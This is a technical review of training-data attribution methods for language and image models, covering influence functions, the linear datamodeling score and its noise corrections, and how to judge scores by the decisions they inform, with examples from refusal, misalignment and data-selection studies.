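Larger changes in the training data can make a method fail completely. Yu and colleagues built a series of datasets that differed in one property at a time and fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on each with three random seeds. In one task, the documents taught the model 50 invented functions, each of which returned a fixed value. The queries asked for these values in a format that the documents about those functions never used.

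For a function described by $N$ documents, the test measured the share of those documents that ranked among the $N$ highest-scored. A random ranking would find 2% of them for any $N$. Increasing the number of documents per function from one to 50 lowered TRAK's share from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's from 70% to 45%. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 35% throughout.

Yu and colleagues then added an equal number of distractors, which were documents in the same format as the queries but about irrelevant functions. EK-FAC's share fell, and TRAK's fell to almost zero for every value of $N$. Adding more functions had much less effect. A test with one document per fact and no distractors would therefore have made TRAK look excellent, although it was nearly useless on the more realistic datasets.

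The gradients still contained the information needed to find the right documents. EK-FAC and even plain gradient similarity found nearly all of them, with or without distractors, when using the log-odds loss and only the ten highest-scored tokens in each document. On a second task, which taught rules for sorting objects, the same changes helped, but the results were still worse than on the first. The second task also worked best with more tokens per document, so this number may need adjusting for each kind of data.

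### Scores from different sets of questions

Changing the queries can also change the ranking. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied refusals by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They scored 200 fine-tuning examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones.

They scored each training example by its estimated effect on a linear model, rather than directly by its effect on the language model's answers. The linear model predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 features of the language model's internal activations. They took one training step on each example and estimated the resulting change $\Delta W$ in the linear model's weights $W$. The example's score is $\Delta W^\top W$, which is positive if the step pushes the weights further in their current direction.

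They repeated this with three sets of prompts. One contained 5,326 harmful prompts, and another contained 3,986, half of which the model had refused. The scores from these two sets had a Spearman correlation of 0.862, and 40 of the top 50 examples were the same. The third set contained 2,500 harmful and 2,500 harmless prompts. Its scores correlated less strongly with those from the harmful sets, at only 0.627 to 0.721.

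The 0.862 is weak evidence of how well scores would agree on new harmful prompts, because both harmful sets came from the same pool of 5,500 prompts and must share at least 3,812. Habibi and colleagues also drew three random samples of 2,000 harmful prompts and compared the average scores of the refusals and the helpful answers. The gap between the averages ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so even its sign depended on the sample.

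The lower agreement with the mixed set may reflect a real difference between the sets rather than an error. The harmful sets test which harmful requests the model refuses, while the mixed set also tests how it tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and different training examples could matter for each. Some of the disagreement may also come from the linear model, which the researchers fitted separately to each set. It predicted refusals only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (69.6% accuracy versus 68.0% on the mixed set).

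Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that the choice of questions mattered less. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects too. They then computed influence scores for its answers to 44 questions about everyday problems, the model's own views, and safety. Removing the highest-scored 20% of examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 45% to 40%. Removing the lowest-scored 20% raised it to almost 55%, while removing random examples barely changed it. Each result came from 12 retraining runs.

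Scores computed from only half the questions worked about as well. That test is slightly lenient, because the researchers evaluated the retrained models on all the questions, including the half used to compute the scores. Scores computed from one type of question also worked reasonably well for the other types, which is better evidence that the scores hold up on new questions. The order of individual examples can change a lot without much effect on the result of removing a fifth of the data, so these results are compatible with the lower correlations in the refusal study.

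The subject of the training data also affected how well scores transferred between models. When Paulo and colleagues compared scores across models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.6 for bad advice about cars, but some were negative for bad advice about careers and education. The result of a transfer test on one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

### Concepts in place of queries

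One way to depend less on particular questions is to score training data for its effect on a general trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, represent a trait such as "evil" by a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations $a$. They replace the gradient of the query's loss in the influence function with the gradient of $v^\top a(q)$, which measures how strongly the trait is active on query $q$:

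$$\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(q)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This takes as much computation as an ordinary influence function, so they also derived cheaper versions. Leaving out the inverse Hessian, as gradient similarity does, gives a product that contains a matrix describing how a parameter change caused by the training example affects activations on the query. Replacing this matrix with the identity matrix gives

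$$v^\top\nabla_aL(z)$$

which doesn't depend on the query at all. *Projection difference* approximates this by comparing activations on the training response with activations on the model's own response to the same prompt. *Vector filter* uses only the activations on the training response. For 1,000 examples, vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference 142 and the full method 1,170, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian.

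To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with mistakes. They removed the highest- or lowest-scored examples, retrained, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were. The full method did best on all four datasets. Training on a highly ranked subset of the insecure code also had a much stronger effect than training on all of it, giving an evil score of about 10% compared with about 1%.

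Vector filter and projection difference need less compute than ordinary influence functions, and they did better at finding harmful examples in opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions. On mathematics, which resembles the test questions much less, vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. A likely reason is that a wrong sum doesn't look evil, even if training on it makes the model behave worse elsewhere. Detecting that effect requires estimating how learning from the sum affects other answers, which vector filter and projection difference don't do.

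Four datasets are too few to show how large a shift has to be before the low-compute versions fail, and the results also depended on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods based on a trait direction. On ordinary human-written conversations, vector filter did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the 5% of conversations that vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score as fine-tuning on all of them (67), with an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. Kowal and colleagues recommend the low-compute versions when the training data and test questions are similar, and gradient-based methods when they differ greatly.

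### Manipulation in distributed training

People who supply training data may also change it to raise their own scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which ten participants keep their data private and send model updates to a central server, which scores each participant's contribution. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the lowest-ranked participant rose to second place by altering its data, and its share of the credit rose from 5% to 17%. The model's accuracy hardly changed, from 76.8% to 77.6%, so monitoring accuracy wouldn't have revealed the manipulation. A common defence that discards unusual updates almost never caught it in the three settings tested. The participant also rose in the other eight combinations of dataset and network, to between fourth and seventh place. In one of them, accuracy rose by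 7 percentage points, so some of the extra credit may have been deserved. The scores measure contributions to accuracy and don't come from influence functions, so the experiment doesn't show that influence functions are equally easy to manipulate, but it is a reason not to base payments on scores that have only been tested on honest data.

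## Checking influence scores before relying on them

Someone who wants influence scores for a new model and dataset usually can't repeat the full tests that researchers ran elsewhere, but they can still check whether the scores are good enough for their purpose. Some of these checks require no retraining.

### Naming the decision and the change

Before computing any scores, it helps to write down the decision they will inform and the change in the data whose effect they have to predict. A prediction such as "If we delete these 500 documents and train again from scratch, this habit will become rarer" can be tested, whereas "Find the documents responsible for this habit" is too vague.

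Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that an estimate of the effect of removing a document doesn't justify conclusions about changing its weight or replacing the whole data mixture. They describe a project to find the sources of toxic output in a language model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33%, but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers then scored single tokens, subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic text, and penalised small clusters of high-scoring tokens during training. This cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, a reduction that testing only the removal of whole documents would have missed.

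### Listing the differences

The next step is to list the differences between the new setting and the one used to validate the method. The list should cover the network architecture and model size, the dataset's size and near-duplicates, the optimiser and learning rate, the checkpoint and layers, and the type of query.

Some differences between settings can be addressed without retraining. One can use a formula that matches the optimiser, choose damping with the rule from Wang and colleagues, and flag the least trustworthy scores with the error proxy from Deng and colleagues. These steps don't establish that the scores are accurate, so the retraining test should match the new setting in every other respect that is practical.

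### Retraining on subsets

Most people will have to measure the LDS on a smaller model, a sample of the data or a short fine-tuning run. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source library with a command for this. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. The average LDS over 50 queries was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. They recommend the method closest to full unrolling that one has the resources to run, but the developers of many downloadable models haven't released the intermediate checkpoints it needs.

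Random subsets can be a poor test for a feature that appears in much of the training data. Many examples of the feature remain after half the data is removed, and a model may need only a few to reproduce it. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) points out that the LDS then underestimates the feature's influence. Removing every example of the feature would be a better test. According to the same paper, training one basic text-to-image model takes about 8 GPU-days, so an LDS with 64 models would take more than 500 GPU-days.

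The LDS also tests only sums of scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which a model succeeds only if it trains on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. The groups are equally important, so they should get equal scores, which gives every pair the same sum. But only four of the six pairs lead to success, so the sums can't predict which pairs succeed.

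People who can do only a few training runs can copy the design that Bouadi and colleagues used for their tabular model. They trained separate models without the highest-ranked 5% of tasks, without the lowest-ranked 5%, and without each of four random 5% samples, giving every model the same number of updates. Removing the lowest-ranked 5% slightly improved the model, by 0.003, while removing the highest-ranked 5% made it worse. This design checks the two ends of the ranking but not the order in between.

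For models too large to retrain, Bergson has a command that measures how well the scores find documents that imply a made-up fact. This tests retrieval, not the effect of removing those documents.

### Correcting the LDS for training noise

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (November 2026), Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse showed how to measure the LDS with less retraining. Their method corrects two errors that usually make the LDS too low.

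One error comes from the randomness of training, some of which remains after averaging over a few seeds. This noise is unrelated to the influence scores, so it adds to the variation in the outputs without adding to their agreement with the predictions. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance between the subsets' true averages. With $R$ seeds per subset, the Pearson correlation becomes

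$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The table gives the median $\lambda$ that Vary and colleagues estimated in three settings, and how much of the true correlation the formula leaves.

| Model and dataset | $\lambda$ | Left with one seed | Left with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% |
| BERT, question answering | 0.19 | 92% | 98% |
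| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |

With the usual five seeds, equally good influence scores would look about a fifth less accurate on CIFAR-10 than on question answering. A lower LDS on a new dataset may therefore mean only that training is noisier there.

Other details of the test also affect the result. Vary and colleagues got an LDS of 0.46 for EK-FAC with GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, while Quirke and colleagues got 0.26. Vary and colleagues averaged scores from ten models and outputs from five seeds, and their training settings differed from those of Quirke and colleagues.

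To correct for noise, one trains at least two models on each subset and measures how much they differ. Suppose the two-model averages have a variance of 2 across subsets, and models trained on the same subset also have a variance of 2. Averaging two models halves the noise variance to 1, so half of the variation between the averages is real. This share is the *reliability* of the outcomes, here 0.5. If the influence scores are perfectly repeatable and the observed correlation is 0.42, the corrected correlation is

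$$\frac{0.42}{\sqrt{0.5}}\approx0.59$$

If the scores also vary between runs, one could divide by the square root of their reliability too. The result would describe an average over very many sets of scores, so it would overstate how well a single set performs. Vary and colleagues instead predict the LDS for the average of a chosen number of sets. Using two sets of scores (five for TRAK on CIFAR-10), they predicted the LDS of larger averages to within 0.008 of the measured values.

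The division is exact only for the Pearson correlation. The LDS uses ranks, and the effect of noise on ranks depends on how the values are spread out, because a small error can reorder two close values but not two distant ones. If the predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, one can convert between the two correlations with

$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\right)$$

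If the 0.42 in the example is a Spearman correlation, it corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.436. The correction raises this to 0.617, which converts back to a Spearman correlation of 0.60. Dividing the Spearman correlation directly gave 0.59, so skipping the conversion makes little difference here. In 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of seeds, the measured Spearman correlation differed from the value predicted for a normal distribution by less than 0.006 on average over queries. The largest differences were on WikiText-2, where the outputs had more extreme values than a normal distribution would.

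With the correction, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed LDS from two seeds per subset, reaching the same accuracy with between a fifth and a half as many training runs. On CIFAR-10, two seeds with the correction gave a less biased estimate of the noise-free LDS than 20 seeds without it.

### Correcting for a small number of subsets

The Spearman correlation is also too low on average when there are few subsets, even without any training noise. With $M$ subsets, its expected value is

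$$\frac{(M-2)\rho+3\tau}{M+1}$$

where $\rho$ is the true Spearman correlation and $\tau$ is the true value of Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is usually closer to zero. If $\rho$ is 0.6 and the values are normal, $\tau$ is about 0.42, so ten subsets would give 0.55 on average and 100 would give 0.595. Averaging over more queries doesn't help, because the result is too low for each of them.

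Solving for $\rho$ gives an estimate without this bias:

$$\frac{(M+1)\hat\rho-3\hat\tau}{M-2}$$

The estimate can be far off for a single query. In the invented example with subsets of A, B, C and D, the Spearman correlation was 0.8 with five subsets. The rankings agreed on eight of the ten pairs of subsets, so tau is 0.6, and the formula gives (6 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6)/3 = 1. That would be a perfect score, even though the predicted ranking put two pairs in the wrong order. The correction removes the average error over many such tests, but a single test with five subsets is still very noisy.

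The corrected estimate works much better for an average over many queries than for a single query. On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 queries, the corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as the ordinary one from 96. With only four subsets, its typical error was 3.2% of the LDS from all 300 subsets. Vary and colleagues averaged 40 seeds per subset, so even four subsets required 160 trained models, but they found similar gains with five seeds per subset. An estimate for one particular query will probably need many more subsets.

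### When the noise correction breaks down

Dividing a correlation by the square root of an estimated reliability is risky if the true reliability may be close to zero. If the true reliability is 0.1 but the estimate is 0.01, the correction multiplies the correlation by 10 instead of about 3.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found this problem when they compared two measures of how hard CIFAR-100 images are to learn. These weren't influence scores, but the correction formula is the same. They averaged each measure over two seeds and calculated the correlation within each of the 100 classes. After the standard correction, 70 classes had impossible correlations, with absolute values above 1 and as high as about 24,000. They also proved that the expected squared error of the correction is infinite, even when the reliabilities come from separate training runs.

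One suggestion is to test whether each reliability is significantly above zero, and to report the uncorrected correlation if either test fails. If both pass, the correlation is divided using the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with 500 items, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 items and reliabilities of 0.2, at least one test failed 87% of the time, so the correlation usually went uncorrected. Cutting impossible values back to 1 was much worse, with an error of 0.52 compared with 0.12 for no correction.

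In an LDS measurement, the subsets take the place of the images. Someone with 50 subsets and very noisy training may be better off reporting the uncorrected LDS and saying that it is probably too low. Vary and colleagues use a simpler safeguard that keeps the noise correction from more than doubling the correlation.

The scores and the outcomes should also come from different training runs. In Li and Ni's data, scores and outcomes from the same run had correlated errors, which can make them appear to agree more than they do. With separate runs and all 50,000 images, their method raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88, which is plausible.

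### Repeating with other seeds

The random seed can affect results even when the test simply removes training data and retrains the model. Yu and colleagues chose facts that one fine-tuned model knew, then trained it again with a new seed and nothing removed. The new model answered only about 86% of them. Anyone who compared a model retrained without some of the data to the original model would wrongly attribute this drop of about 14 points to the removal. The comparison should include several models trained on all the data with different seeds.

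It is also worth computing the scores again on models with other seeds, especially before using them to choose data for a new run.

### Comparing with simpler methods

Influence scores should do better than random choice, keyword search and plain gradient similarity, which take less computation. When Yu and colleagues removed every document labelled as stating any of 50 facts, accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 points. It fell by 15 points when they removed the documents selected by BM25, a keyword search method, although these included only 76% of the labelled ones. Removing the documents chosen by TRAK, EK-FAC or gradient similarity with the log-odds loss lowered accuracy even more. Keyword search is therefore a strong baseline, and the documents labelled as stating a fact aren't necessarily the ones that most affect accuracy on it.

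Bouadi and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they looked for training tasks that taught their model to use misleading shortcuts. These tasks were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the whole dataset, and 1.60 times as common in the influence function's top 5%. But the influence function was better at identifying which of those tasks mattered when removed.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on three uses of attribution in language models. The table gives results for models with 8 billion parameters. The first two columns give accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K) after fine-tuning on the selected data. The next two measure how well each method found unsafe examples when fewer than 100 were mixed into 10,000 ordinary conversations. A perfect score is 1. The last column, for tracing facts, gives the share of relevant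 documents among the top 50.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | Unsafe data | Unsafe data, with refusals added | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60.2 | 59.6 | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | – | – | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Gradient similarity, equal lengths | 58.4 | 57.8 | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |

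The ranking of the methods changes from column to column. BM25 did best on mathematics and worst on facts. LESS was better than gradient similarity at finding unsafe data, and worse than it when the training set also contained safe refusals of harmful requests, which look similar to the unsafe data. But some of the differences are small. Three random selections scored between 59.1 and 60.1 on mathematics, so BM25's 60.2 is barely higher than the best of them.

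The design of the test also affects how methods rank. In earlier fact-tracing tests, BM25 often ranked first because the right documents shared words with the query. When Jiao and colleagues replaced names in those documents with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, BM25 lost its advantage.

Sometimes attribution isn't needed. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, scored 0.827 on the unsafe data and 0.817 with refusals added. In a test of selecting pretraining data, a classifier that rated text for educational value did best. Gradient similarity did no better than BM25, although it took 11 times as much computation as random choice.

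### Judging scores by the decisions they improve

Jiao and colleagues argue for tests like these because the LDS needs hundreds of training runs and still doesn't measure how useful the scores are for a given task. Matlin and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers should judge attribution for pretraining by whether it selects better data than simpler methods do with the same total compute, including the compute used to calculate the scores. A model may gain little more from data that helped it earlier, so even perfectly accurate scores for a finished run could be a poor guide to what to train it on next.

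This is a good standard for choosing data. If the selected data reliably produces a better model with the same amount of compute, the user has little reason to care about the LDS.

A good decision based on influence scores doesn't prove that the scores are right. Matlin and colleagues accept that a successful change in the data doesn't confirm the explanation behind it. Wang and colleagues note that tests based on one application measure only part of a method's quality.

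Retraining is also useful when a decision based on influence scores turns out badly. The scores may have been wrong, or they may have been right about the earlier training run but led to a mistaken idea. Matlin and colleagues suggest retraining small models to find out which happened. Without that check, someone could discard a good idea because the scores were wrong, or keep relying on inaccurate scores because one idea happened to work.

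### Single examples or groups

If only groups keep their place in the ranking across seeds, as in the arithmetic experiment, it is safer to act on groups than on single examples. The retraining test should then remove whole groups, because Heo and colleagues found that adding up single scores misses the overlap between examples.

Matlin and colleagues warn that groups can also be too broad, because opposite effects within a group can cancel out. If a group seems to have no effect, it may be worth splitting it and testing the parts.

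### How much evidence each use needs

| Use | What the scores must get right | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting data for review | More real problems near the top than simpler methods find | A search for known or planted problems |
| Choosing training data | The combined effect of the selection | Models trained on the selection and on random selections of equal size |
| Explaining a behaviour | Which data caused it | Removal and retraining with several seeds, compared with random removal |
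| Paying contributors | The sign and size of each contributor's effect | Repeated retraining without each contributor's data |

Weak influence scores can still be useful for shortlisting examples to review. Suppose 1% of a dataset is faulty and a reviewer has time to read 1,000 examples. A random sample would contain about 10 faulty ones. If a shortlist based on the scores contained 30, the scores would be well worth using, even though 97% of the shortlist would be fine. The reviewer still couldn't conclude that the rest of the dataset was clean.

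A claim about what caused a behaviour needs a retraining test. Quirke and colleagues ran such a test by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on biology text and removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most helpful for a biology test. The loss on that biology test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing random tokens. Legal claims also need other evidence. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) warns that attribution scores alone don't establish copying or a right to compensation.

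Influence scores are even harder to rely on for paying artists. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, fine-tuned a music generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then trained it 22 more times, leaving out one catalogue each time. They measured how this changed the loss on 200 generated pieces. Scores from EK-FAC and from D-TRAK, a relative of TRAK, ranked the artists' contributions about equally well, but differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. The difference in scale wouldn't affect payments if the artists shared a fixed sum in proportion to their scores, but it would if each were paid a set rate per point. For 6 of the 22 artists, EK-FAC's scores tended to fall as the real contribution rose, which is a problem under either scheme.

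Zhang and colleagues also worked out how much of an artist's pay should depend on the score. Let $a$ be the real contribution and $\hat a$ the score. Their royalty rate is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat a,a)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat a)}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the artist dislikes uncertain income. A fixed fee makes up the rest. For a typical artist, the variance of the real contributions was only about 0.05 times that of the errors in the rescaled scores. If those errors are unrelated to the contributions, the second fraction is about 0.05, and with $\alpha=2$ the royalty would be 2.4% of the revenue attributed to the artist. At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for royalties to work better than a fixed fee. In a second experiment, with 100 artists and a model that writes melodies and chords, none did.

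The formula assumes someone wants pay to reflect contribution. In the same economic model, a platform that cared only about profit would always pay a fixed fee. The music scores may be somewhat better than they look, because Zhang and colleagues trained only one model for each catalogue they removed, so some of the apparent error could be training noise. Repeating each removal with several seeds would show how much of the error is noise.
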